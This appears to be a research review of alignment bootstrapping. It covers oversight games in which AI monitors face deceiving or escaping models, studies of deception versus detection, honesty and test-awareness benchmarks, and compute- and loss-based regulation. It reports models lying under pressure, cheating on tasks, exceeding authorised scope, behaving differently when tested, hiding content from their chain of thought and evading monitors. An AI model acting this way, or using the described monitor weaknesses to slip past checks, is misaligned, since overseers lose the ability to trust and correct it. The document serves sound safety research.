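| Game | The Guard's job | As Guards become more capable | As Houdinis become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
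| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | They improve | Little change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden mafia player | They improve | They improve, but more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | They improve slightly | They improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | They improve | Little change | 9.4% |

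The last column is an extrapolation. The general scores of the 14 models in the study ranged from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of GPT-4o), a span of 274 points, so no Guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. The estimates also assume that every model lies exactly on the fitted lines and that neither side reaches a ceiling. Engels and colleagues expect success rates to fall further at larger gaps.

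Debate's 51.7% success rate is less of an exception than it seems, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time. In the other three games a random player almost never wins, so a 10% success rate there reflects some skill. More encouragingly, judges in Debate improved with general capability, while debaters became no harder to judge. The same pattern appeared with two other sets of questions. With a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, neither side improved much.

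Backdoor Code worried the researchers most because Houdinis gained more from general capability than Guards did. To win, a Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests, misbehaved on a chosen input and did not make the Guard suspicious. Stronger models won more often only because more of their programs met the first two conditions. Among the programs that did, the Guard was just as likely to catch one written by a strong model as one written by a weak model.

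The Houdini's score in this game therefore rose because of ordinary programming skill, with no sign of greater skill at hiding. An overseer still has more working backdoors to deal with. But anyone who used the score to track deception would mistake a jump in programming skill for a jump in deception skill. They might also miss a real jump in deception skill if programming skill fell at the same time.

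In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI at a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the story and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Stronger Houdinis did no better, even after the researchers changed the rules to try to favor them. The outcome depends on one fairly weak model's judgment of what is plausible in a story, so the result is weak evidence about whether stronger models would be better at escaping.

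### When several small steps beat one large step

Engels and colleagues call alignment bootstrapping "nested scalable oversight". In their version, a Houdini that loses becomes the trusted Guard for the next step, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

If the game score rises one point for each point of general score in both roles, the chance of success over n steps is

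[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]ⁿ

D is the general gap between the first overseer and the final system. A is the overseer's advantage, the number of points by which a Guard outscores an equally capable Houdini in the game. More steps make each contest easier, because D/n shrinks, but they also add chances to fail. For a general gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
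| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 19% | 83% |
| 20 | below 0.0001% | 7% | 76% |

With an 800-point advantage, dividing the gap into seven steps raises the chance of success from 9% to 83%. With no advantage, taking smaller steps lowers the chance of success. The chance of winning each contest is then at most 50%, however small the steps are, so the chance of winning 20 in a row is at most about one in a million. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, but its chance of success is only one in a thousand.

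There can be too many steps even when the advantage is large. The researchers show that as the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10) / 400, or about one step for every 174 points of general capability. A gap of 1,200 points gives about seven steps.

Small steps are therefore not enough to make bootstrapping safe. The overseer also needs an advantage that doesn't come from being more capable, such as access to the successor's internal workings.

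If Guards gain more than Houdinis from each point of general capability, the overseer's advantage grows along the chain. This happened in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, so the overseer's initial advantage shrank and eventually reversed. Two steps were best there for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

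The formula can also show what a skill jump would do. In the seven-step chain with an 800-point advantage, each step succeeds about 97% of the time. Suppose one successor's score for deceiving is 400 points higher than its general capability predicts. The chance of success at that step drops to 79%, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds drops from 83% to 67%.

Smaller irregularities also lower the chain's chance of success. If the gap at every step varied randomly around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 200 points, the chain would succeed about 72% of the time. Successors that are unusually good at deceiving hurt the overseer's chances more than unusually bad ones help, because the overseer was already going to win 97% of the time. The theory leaves out this variation, so its success rates are probably too high for any game in which the overseer has a large advantage.

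The theory also optimistically assumes that a Houdini that loses is ready to become the next trusted Guard. Catching a system in a deception does not make it honest, so somebody still has to retrain it and check whether the retraining worked. Engels and colleagues tested only single contests, not a whole chain, and they acknowledge that success at one step may depend on what happened at earlier ones.

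They also point out that a company might have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of systems. If any failure were permanent, a chain that works 83% of the time would be more likely than not to have failed by the end of the fourth round.

### Whether deceiving improves faster than detecting

The first experiments suggested that stronger models might be better deceivers, but the evidence was mixed. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, had four OpenAI models play a murder mystery in which the players vote on whom to banish. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the players banished the killer less often when the more advanced model played that role. But these comparisons reuse the results of only 16 pairings, and GPT-3.5 beat the more advanced GPT-4 on most measures.

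Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, asked four models to argue for wrong answers to exam questions, then showed the arguments to the same four models. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from about 70% to 20%. More capable models were slightly harder to mislead but no better at misleading others.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that deception is improving faster than detection. In the video game of that name, most players are crewmates, who complete tasks and vote to eject suspects, while the others are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. The researchers ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They calculated a deception Elo from a model's results as an impostor and a detection Elo from its results as a crewmate.

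Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 scored much higher at deception than other models, but about the same as smaller and older models at detection. Deception scores also rose with release date, while detection scores did not. If this held for real oversight, it would be bad for bootstrapping, because each successor would be better at deceiving than the last while overseers hardly improved.

The design probably exaggerates the difference. The seven players in a game could all be different models. An impostor wins or loses with one partner and a crewmate with four, so a crewmate's own skill affects its result less. Detection scores would then be close together even if some models were much better detectors.

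*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) avoided this problem by having one model play all the crewmates and another play all the impostors. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games of *Among Us* with 21 models, including some games in which a model played against copies of itself. Before and after each discussion, he asked the players how strongly they suspected one another. He could then measure deception directly, by how much an impostor lowered the crewmates' suspicion of it.

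Across 20 models, the Elo score for crewmates correlated at 0.81 with how accurately they identified impostors. The score for impostors correlated at only 0.22 with how well they reduced suspicion, and at 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress in the game. When models played against copies of themselves, every model, as the impostor, left the crewmates more suspicious of it on average than they were before the discussion. Among open models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

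Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings cannot measure deception. This is a serious problem for deception Elo, though his own measure has weaknesses. With 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.25 to 0.6. His software also gave impostors possible cover stories, which may have hidden differences in how well the models could invent their own. And discussions usually follow a murder, when suspicion of the guilty player might rise anyway, so an impostor that kept the rise small would get a negative score even though it may have deceived quite well.

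*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) also found little connection between deception and winning in the same game. Across 1,100 games, the number of deceptive statements did not predict who won, but impostors made more of them in games with more ejections. If impostors deceive most when they are already in trouble, deception could help them even though it doesn't predict wins. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, so the results can't show how deception changes with capability.

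A simpler game gives cleaner estimates. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a contest between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is and tries to convince a villager, while the mafioso denies it. The researchers ran 14,000 games with ten models and fitted this formula:

log-odds that the mafioso wins = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If v is zero, the villager votes at random. The formula's predictions for results left out of the fit had 77% less error than a constant guess of one half.

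It also implies that a more responsive villager (a higher v) makes the mafioso more likely to win when the mafioso is more convincing than the detective. An overseer that relies on a truthful adviser, as in Debate, could have the same problem.

Each model gets three separate scores, so Costa and Vicente could see whether the skills rise together. They found that models specialised strongly and that larger ones had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, identified the mafioso 85.7% of the time as a villager. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when it came out, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing and worse than some much smaller models. On an Elo scale, the difference is about 300 points.

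This is the clearest case in these games of an oversight-relevant skill not tracking general capability. But it may partly reflect habits. Claude Sonnet 4 might be able to judge confident accusations and still be wary of them, and a different prompt might change its score. Detectives also gained about seven percentage points when they spoke last.

Outside games, too, detection seems to depend on more than general capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. They fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score, and the size of the shortfall had no detectable link to general capability, though a sample of nine is large enough to detect only a strong link.

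The studies disagree about whether deception or detection improves faster as models become more capable. Engels and colleagues found that detection gained more in Mafia. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that deception gained more in *Among Us*, but Mirakhor found the opposite in the same game. The answer evidently depends on the rules and on how researchers score each skill, so none of these trends reliably predicts how real overseers will fare.

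### How far games represent real oversight

No frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Nobody can yet check whether a model's results in these games predict how well it oversees real work.

The games assign a model the role of deceiver, so they measure its ability to deceive rather than its inclination to. This is reasonable for safety planning, since an overseer should be able to cope with a successor that does try to deceive it. But some models resist the role. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out, and GPT-3.5 declined to argue for the wrong answer in about 16% of the explanations that Heitkoetter and colleagues checked. A low deception score can therefore reflect unwillingness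 rather than inability, and a change in training could remove that unwillingness without making the model generally more capable.

A game's rules can affect who wins more than the players' skill does. In Mirakhor's games with four crewmates, adding a second impostor cut the crewmates' win rate from 94% to 46%, a drop equivalent to almost 500 Elo points, although their ability to identify impostors fell much less. Real oversight may involve many copies of a successor working at once. If the copies cooperated to deceive their overseer, an overseer that had been tested against only one copy could do far worse than expected.

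Real overseers can also have better tools than a player in a game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise dishonesty in other settings, then tried them on *Among Us*. Given one deceptive and one honest output, the best probes gave the deceptive one a higher dishonesty score over 95% of the time. Bootstrapping needs this kind of advantage, which doesn't depend on the overseer being a better judge of conversation. However, the researchers tested the probes on only one model, Phi-4, and acknowledge that the probes may partly respond to words associated with the impostor's role. They had not yet tested whether more skilled deceivers are as easy to detect.

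The tasks are simpler than real ones. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and real attacks on software can involve many files. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. *Lies We Can See* (2026) points out that text-based games leave out deception through physical behaviour, though this matters less for an overseer that reviews code or research.

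Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. Their exact success rates are the least reliable part of the study because they depend on old models, invented tasks and an extrapolation. The result that small steps fail when the overseer has no advantage is more reliable, because it follows from multiplying the chances of success at each step and doesn't depend on any particular game.

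## Tests of honesty, deception and situational awareness compared with general capability

Developers and independent researchers test models for honesty, knowledge of their own situation and the ability to recognise a test. More capable models are mostly better at recognising tests, though a change in training can improve that skill as much as a very large increase in size. How often a model lies under pressure seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is. Some of these scores have changed sharply from one release to the next, but the sharpest changes were in how models tend to behave rather than in how skilled they are.

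### Correlating safety tests with a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks would allow this, they measured how closely each one follows general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of zero and the same spread.
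2. They calculated the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variation, and used each model's value on it as its capability score.
3. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the capability scores.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
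| ETHICS | Knowing what people consider right and wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ordinary capability tests. On the last two benchmarks, more capable models behaved worse. The paper suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but it warns against assuming either pattern for a benchmark without measuring it.

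*Safetywashing* treats a high correlation with general capability as a weakness in a safety benchmark. For alignment bootstrapping, a high correlation would be reassuring, because the overall gain in capability would then predict the gain in the skill. But the results date from 2024 and are imprecise because they cover only 26 models. The true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to −0.15.

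Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar analysis on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Capability scores correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where more capable models again tended to behave worse.

R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior by AI agents, a skill an overseer needs. The model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. So whether this skill tracks general knowledge depends on whether false alarms or missed dangers matter more. The benchmark's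 headline score is a poor guide, since a model that labeled every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models. In a quarter of random samples of seven from those 18, it was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

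### Ability and inclination

How often a model deceives its overseer depends on two things:

deceptions per task = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

How often a model deceives its overseer depends on its inclination to try and its ability to succeed. Suppose model N tries to mislead its overseer on 1% of tasks and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, so it deceives the overseer on 0.3% of tasks. If a change in training raises the attempts to 10% of tasks, successful deceptions rise tenfold to 3%, although the model is no more skilled. The overseer will probably notice, because the attempts it catches also rise tenfold, from 0.7% of tasks to 7%.

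A jump in ability is much harder to see. If the model still tries to deceive its overseer on 1% of tasks but succeeds 95% of the time, successful deceptions roughly triple. The overseer, however, catches it on only 0.05% of tasks instead of 0.7%, so anyone who counted only the caught attempts would conclude that the model had become far more honest.

The games in the previous section mostly measured what models can do, while most safety benchmarks measure what they tend to do. *Lies We Can See* compared 12 models' scores on an honesty benchmark with their success as impostors in a game and found no significant relationship. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, for example, scored high on honesty but were about average as impostors. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and answering a single question is very different from playing a long game. Still, a high honesty score should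 not be taken as evidence that a model would be bad at deceiving if it tried.

### Knowledge of its own situation

A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is, can work out its circumstances, and can act on that knowledge. The best-known test is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), SAD has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test how models answer questions and follow instructions. In one category, a model reads a short text and decides whether it comes from a test or from real use (deployment).

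Laine's team found that scores on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU only partly predicted scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Chat models also scored higher on SAD than the base models they came from, but not on general knowledge. Training a model to be an assistant can therefore improve its situational awareness without raising its score on a knowledge test.

A model may not need much training to learn to pass a test. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes an experiment in which models could pass a test after researchers trained them on a written description of it, without examples. Any training data that describe how companies test their models could presumably have a similar effect.

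SAD scores are also sensitive to wording. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on neutral paraphrases of SAD questions about whether a prompt came from a test. Accuracy fell by five percentage points on average and fell significantly in 13 models, though some improved. A small gap between two neighbouring models on one version of the questions could therefore reflect how they handle the wording rather than a difference in situational awareness.

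### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in recent commercial models, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful done or to assess the model. The transcript's rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

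Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

All 12 models did much better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the three commercial developers' newest models scored higher than that developer's older ones. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release. Google's two scored 0.76 and 0.87, and Anthropic's three scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89.

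This looks like a skill that improves along with general capability. The two largest gains don't show a jump within a small step, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Google released Gemini 3 Pro between the two models tested. OpenAI's smaller gains look smooth. But with only two or three models per company, we can't tell how large a normal gain is, or whether any one gain is abnormal.

The measurement errors are also about as large as many of the gains. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that every model rated real transcripts written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts, when it should have accounted for none.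 The scores above do not include their correction for this bias.

Asking a model directly probably gives an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. A model that concealed what it could recognise would score too low, and nobody has tested for such concealment.

Nayan and colleagues studied 37 smaller open models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) and found that training mattered more than size. The best model scored 0.714 on their set of chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, whereas instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. Gaining 0.17 from size alone would require a model more than 250 times as large. Letting models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

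This is good evidence that training can quickly change a skill that matters for oversight, but the overall gain may not have been small. Instruction tuning improves many other scores, partly because a base model may have the relevant knowledge but still fail to answer the question.

Many of these models were recognising the format of a test rather than its purpose. When the researchers used prompts that separate the two, such as a real request in the format of a benchmark, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also found that small models mostly rely on format, while the largest ones it tested begin to use context. If that pattern continues, several generations of models could fail to detect tests disguised as ordinary work before the next generation detects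 them.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compares six measures of evaluation awareness across the open models, including how well a model recognises tests in chat transcripts, how well it recognises them when the format gives no clue, and how strongly its internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. However, with about 35 models, a correlation below roughly a third would not reach significance, so the measures could still share a modest common factor.

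### Knowingly saying false things

A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken rather than lying. Many tests of honesty don't separate the two, so a model can appear more honest because it knows more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does separate them. For each of 1,500 factual claims, it first asks the model several neutral questions to establish what the model believes. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a client whom the truth would embarrass. A statement under pressure that contradicts the model's stated belief counts as a lie, and the honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie.

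In early 2025, lie rates among well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Other versions of the honesty score gave weaker correlations, according to a post also called *The MASK Benchmark*. The researchers were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

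Later figures show a different pattern. *Smarter models lie less* compared MASK honesty scores with three capability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each. The correlation was 0.47 with LiveBench (95% interval 0.15 to 0.71), 0.52 with the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, where the interval included zero. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* then tested seven newer models. Most were about as honest as the original downward trend predicted, or less honest, but two were far more honest than predicted and were also among the most accurate.

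If honesty depended mainly on capability, the correlation between them should not have changed from clearly negative to clearly positive within a few months. Differences between developers seem to matter more. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88% while the other models scored around 45%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% in April 2026, which only equalled the company's earlier record, set by Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5. On one test of factual knowledge, though, it raised the best score from about 46% to 70%. The MASK score had little room left to rise, but a small model could hardly have tied with Mythos Preview if honesty required great capability.

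Honesty scores can change a lot without a new model. In the original study, telling models always to be honest raised their scores by about 12%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B while it ran raised its score from 54% to as much as 81%.

If we treat the 0.47 correlation with LiveBench as a loading, the earlier formula for skill jumps gives an honesty score about a 15% chance of rising by a full standard deviation in one small step, and about a 12% chance of falling by as much. The chance of such a rise was 3% for a loading of 0.9, which means a much closer connection to capability.

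None of this measures how well a model lies. MASK doesn't score whether a lie is convincing, and some of its prompts are direct requests for a false statement, so a low score can partly reflect obedience. A model also improves its score by evading the question. Scale AI's *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, reports that models evaded the question or had no clear belief in roughly 25 to 35% of cases.

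### When a model recognises the test

A model that misbehaves less in tests may be better behaved, or may only be better at recognising tests. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

observed rate of misbehaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose models never misbehave in tests they recognise. If model N misbehaves 20% of the time in real use and recognises half of its tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 10%. If model N+1 misbehaves 40% of the time in real use but recognises 90% of its tests, the developer measures 4%, and may report that misbehaviour has more than halved when it has doubled.

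Some developers and evaluators have refused to rely on test results because the model appeared to recognise the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised this when it didn't write it down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment for the same reason.

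Real models don't follow the formula exactly. The same paper cites a finding that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other findings that models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and that training models on knowledge about evaluations may make them safer even if they never mention a test.

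Nayan and colleagues found that telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their compliance with harmful requests by about five percentage points, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it by about six. In a separate experiment, they adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B so that it treated prompts more like tests, and it became less safe. Models may behave badly in a test because they treat the consequences as imaginary. Test recognition can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the direction may differ between models.

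### Neighbouring models

A few published comparisons use the same test on an earlier and a later model.

| Models | Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, with reasoning | MASK honesty score | 82% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 | MASK honesty score | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Recognising tests (AUROC) | 0.76 | 0.87 |

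The first three rows measure inclination, and the last measures an ability. Sonnet 4 came out about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lied about a quarter as often. That is a gain of 1.5 in log-odds, twice the median gain across tests from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. DeepSeek's update came after a similar interval, but its honesty score changed by no more than the margin of error.

The most striking change is from Sol to Astra, which scored only about four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go outside its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

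Sol was an unusually bad starting point for comparison. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR had caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model tested in the same environment. The successor to such an unusual model will probably be closer to the norm. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's good results may also reflect the model recognizing that it was being tested. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

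The same release also improved an ability that makes oversight harder. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra underperformed on tests without being noticed when OpenAI told it to, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

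Of these cases, this one comes closest to the danger for alignment bootstrapping. The model apparently became less inclined to misbehave but better at hiding misbehaviour, so someone who looked only at the flags would see an improvement. But OpenAI's overview gives no scores for the loss of monitorability, so we can't tell from it whether the model's ability to hide misbehaviour rose more than it normally would with a four-point overall gain.

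In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic says that the model improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. It also says that Sonnet 5 mentions that it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising the tests. But Sonnet 5 may also recognise tests no more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, and just mention it more.

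### General reasoning or a change in training

These skills may follow from general reasoning. A model that can work out who wrote a document and why can use the same reasoning to recognize that the document is a test. The steady gains in *EvalDetectBench* fit this explanation, as does a result that Li and colleagues cite, in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded after training aimed purely at capabilities. If this is the whole explanation, large isolated jumps in these skills are unlikely.

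The other reading is that training can raise one of these skills alone. According to Li and colleagues, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes researchers who deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Much of Claude Opus 4.5's test awareness came from a single dataset.

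The two readings are compatible if general ability determines what a model can work out, and training determines whether it uses that information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be told apart from real ones by the internal activity of all six open models it studied. Nayan and colleagues found that paraphrasing the SAD questions could cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 58% to 34%. They also found that probes of models' internal activity still separated tests from real use almost perfectly, so the information was present even though the model's answers did not reflect it.

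If a model already contains much of the information needed to recognise a test, a little training could be enough to make it act on that information. Test recognition would then jump with almost no gain in overall capability. The same could be true of deception, which also depends on knowing what the overseer can see, but these experiments did not test that. They also used much smaller models than any realistic bootstrapping plan would.

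## Measuring and regulating capability skill by skill

Laws, company risk assessments and recent proposals to slow AI development often depend on a single number. A model can stay within the limit on that number while one dangerous skill jumps. Separate limits for each skill would catch many of these jumps, but they require much more testing, and each added skill leads to more false alarms.

### Compute thresholds and index trends

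The measure lawmakers use most often is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for later fine-tuning.

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws rest on the doubtful assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before they answer.

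According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models fall below the state's threshold, though the company may still have duties under the law if it has trained a larger model.

Anthropic uses its version of the Epoch index in its risk assessments. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, traces this use to the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measures how far a new model lies above the trend of earlier ones. It also checks whether the trend has become steeper, which could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. An overall score suits that question, but it's much less useful for finding out whether one model can deceive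 another.

Congress is considering a more direct limit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). How well such a limit works depends on the quantity it applies to, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what that quantity should be.

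### The dispute over pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers base shared safety standards on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A loss of 0.90 means that the model gave the right tokens a geometric average probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.

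Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A model line would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate but would take about six or seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to develop better oversight.

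Losses are also hard to compare between different companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose the logarithms of the token probabilities for one passage add up to −20 for each of two models. If the first model divides the passage into 20 tokens and the second into 25, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

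Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

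The choice of measure is a risk for anyone who plans to align AI in small steps, because a company could truthfully call the same step tiny or enormous. From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed, but the index rose 22 points, equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic's scores had been rising.

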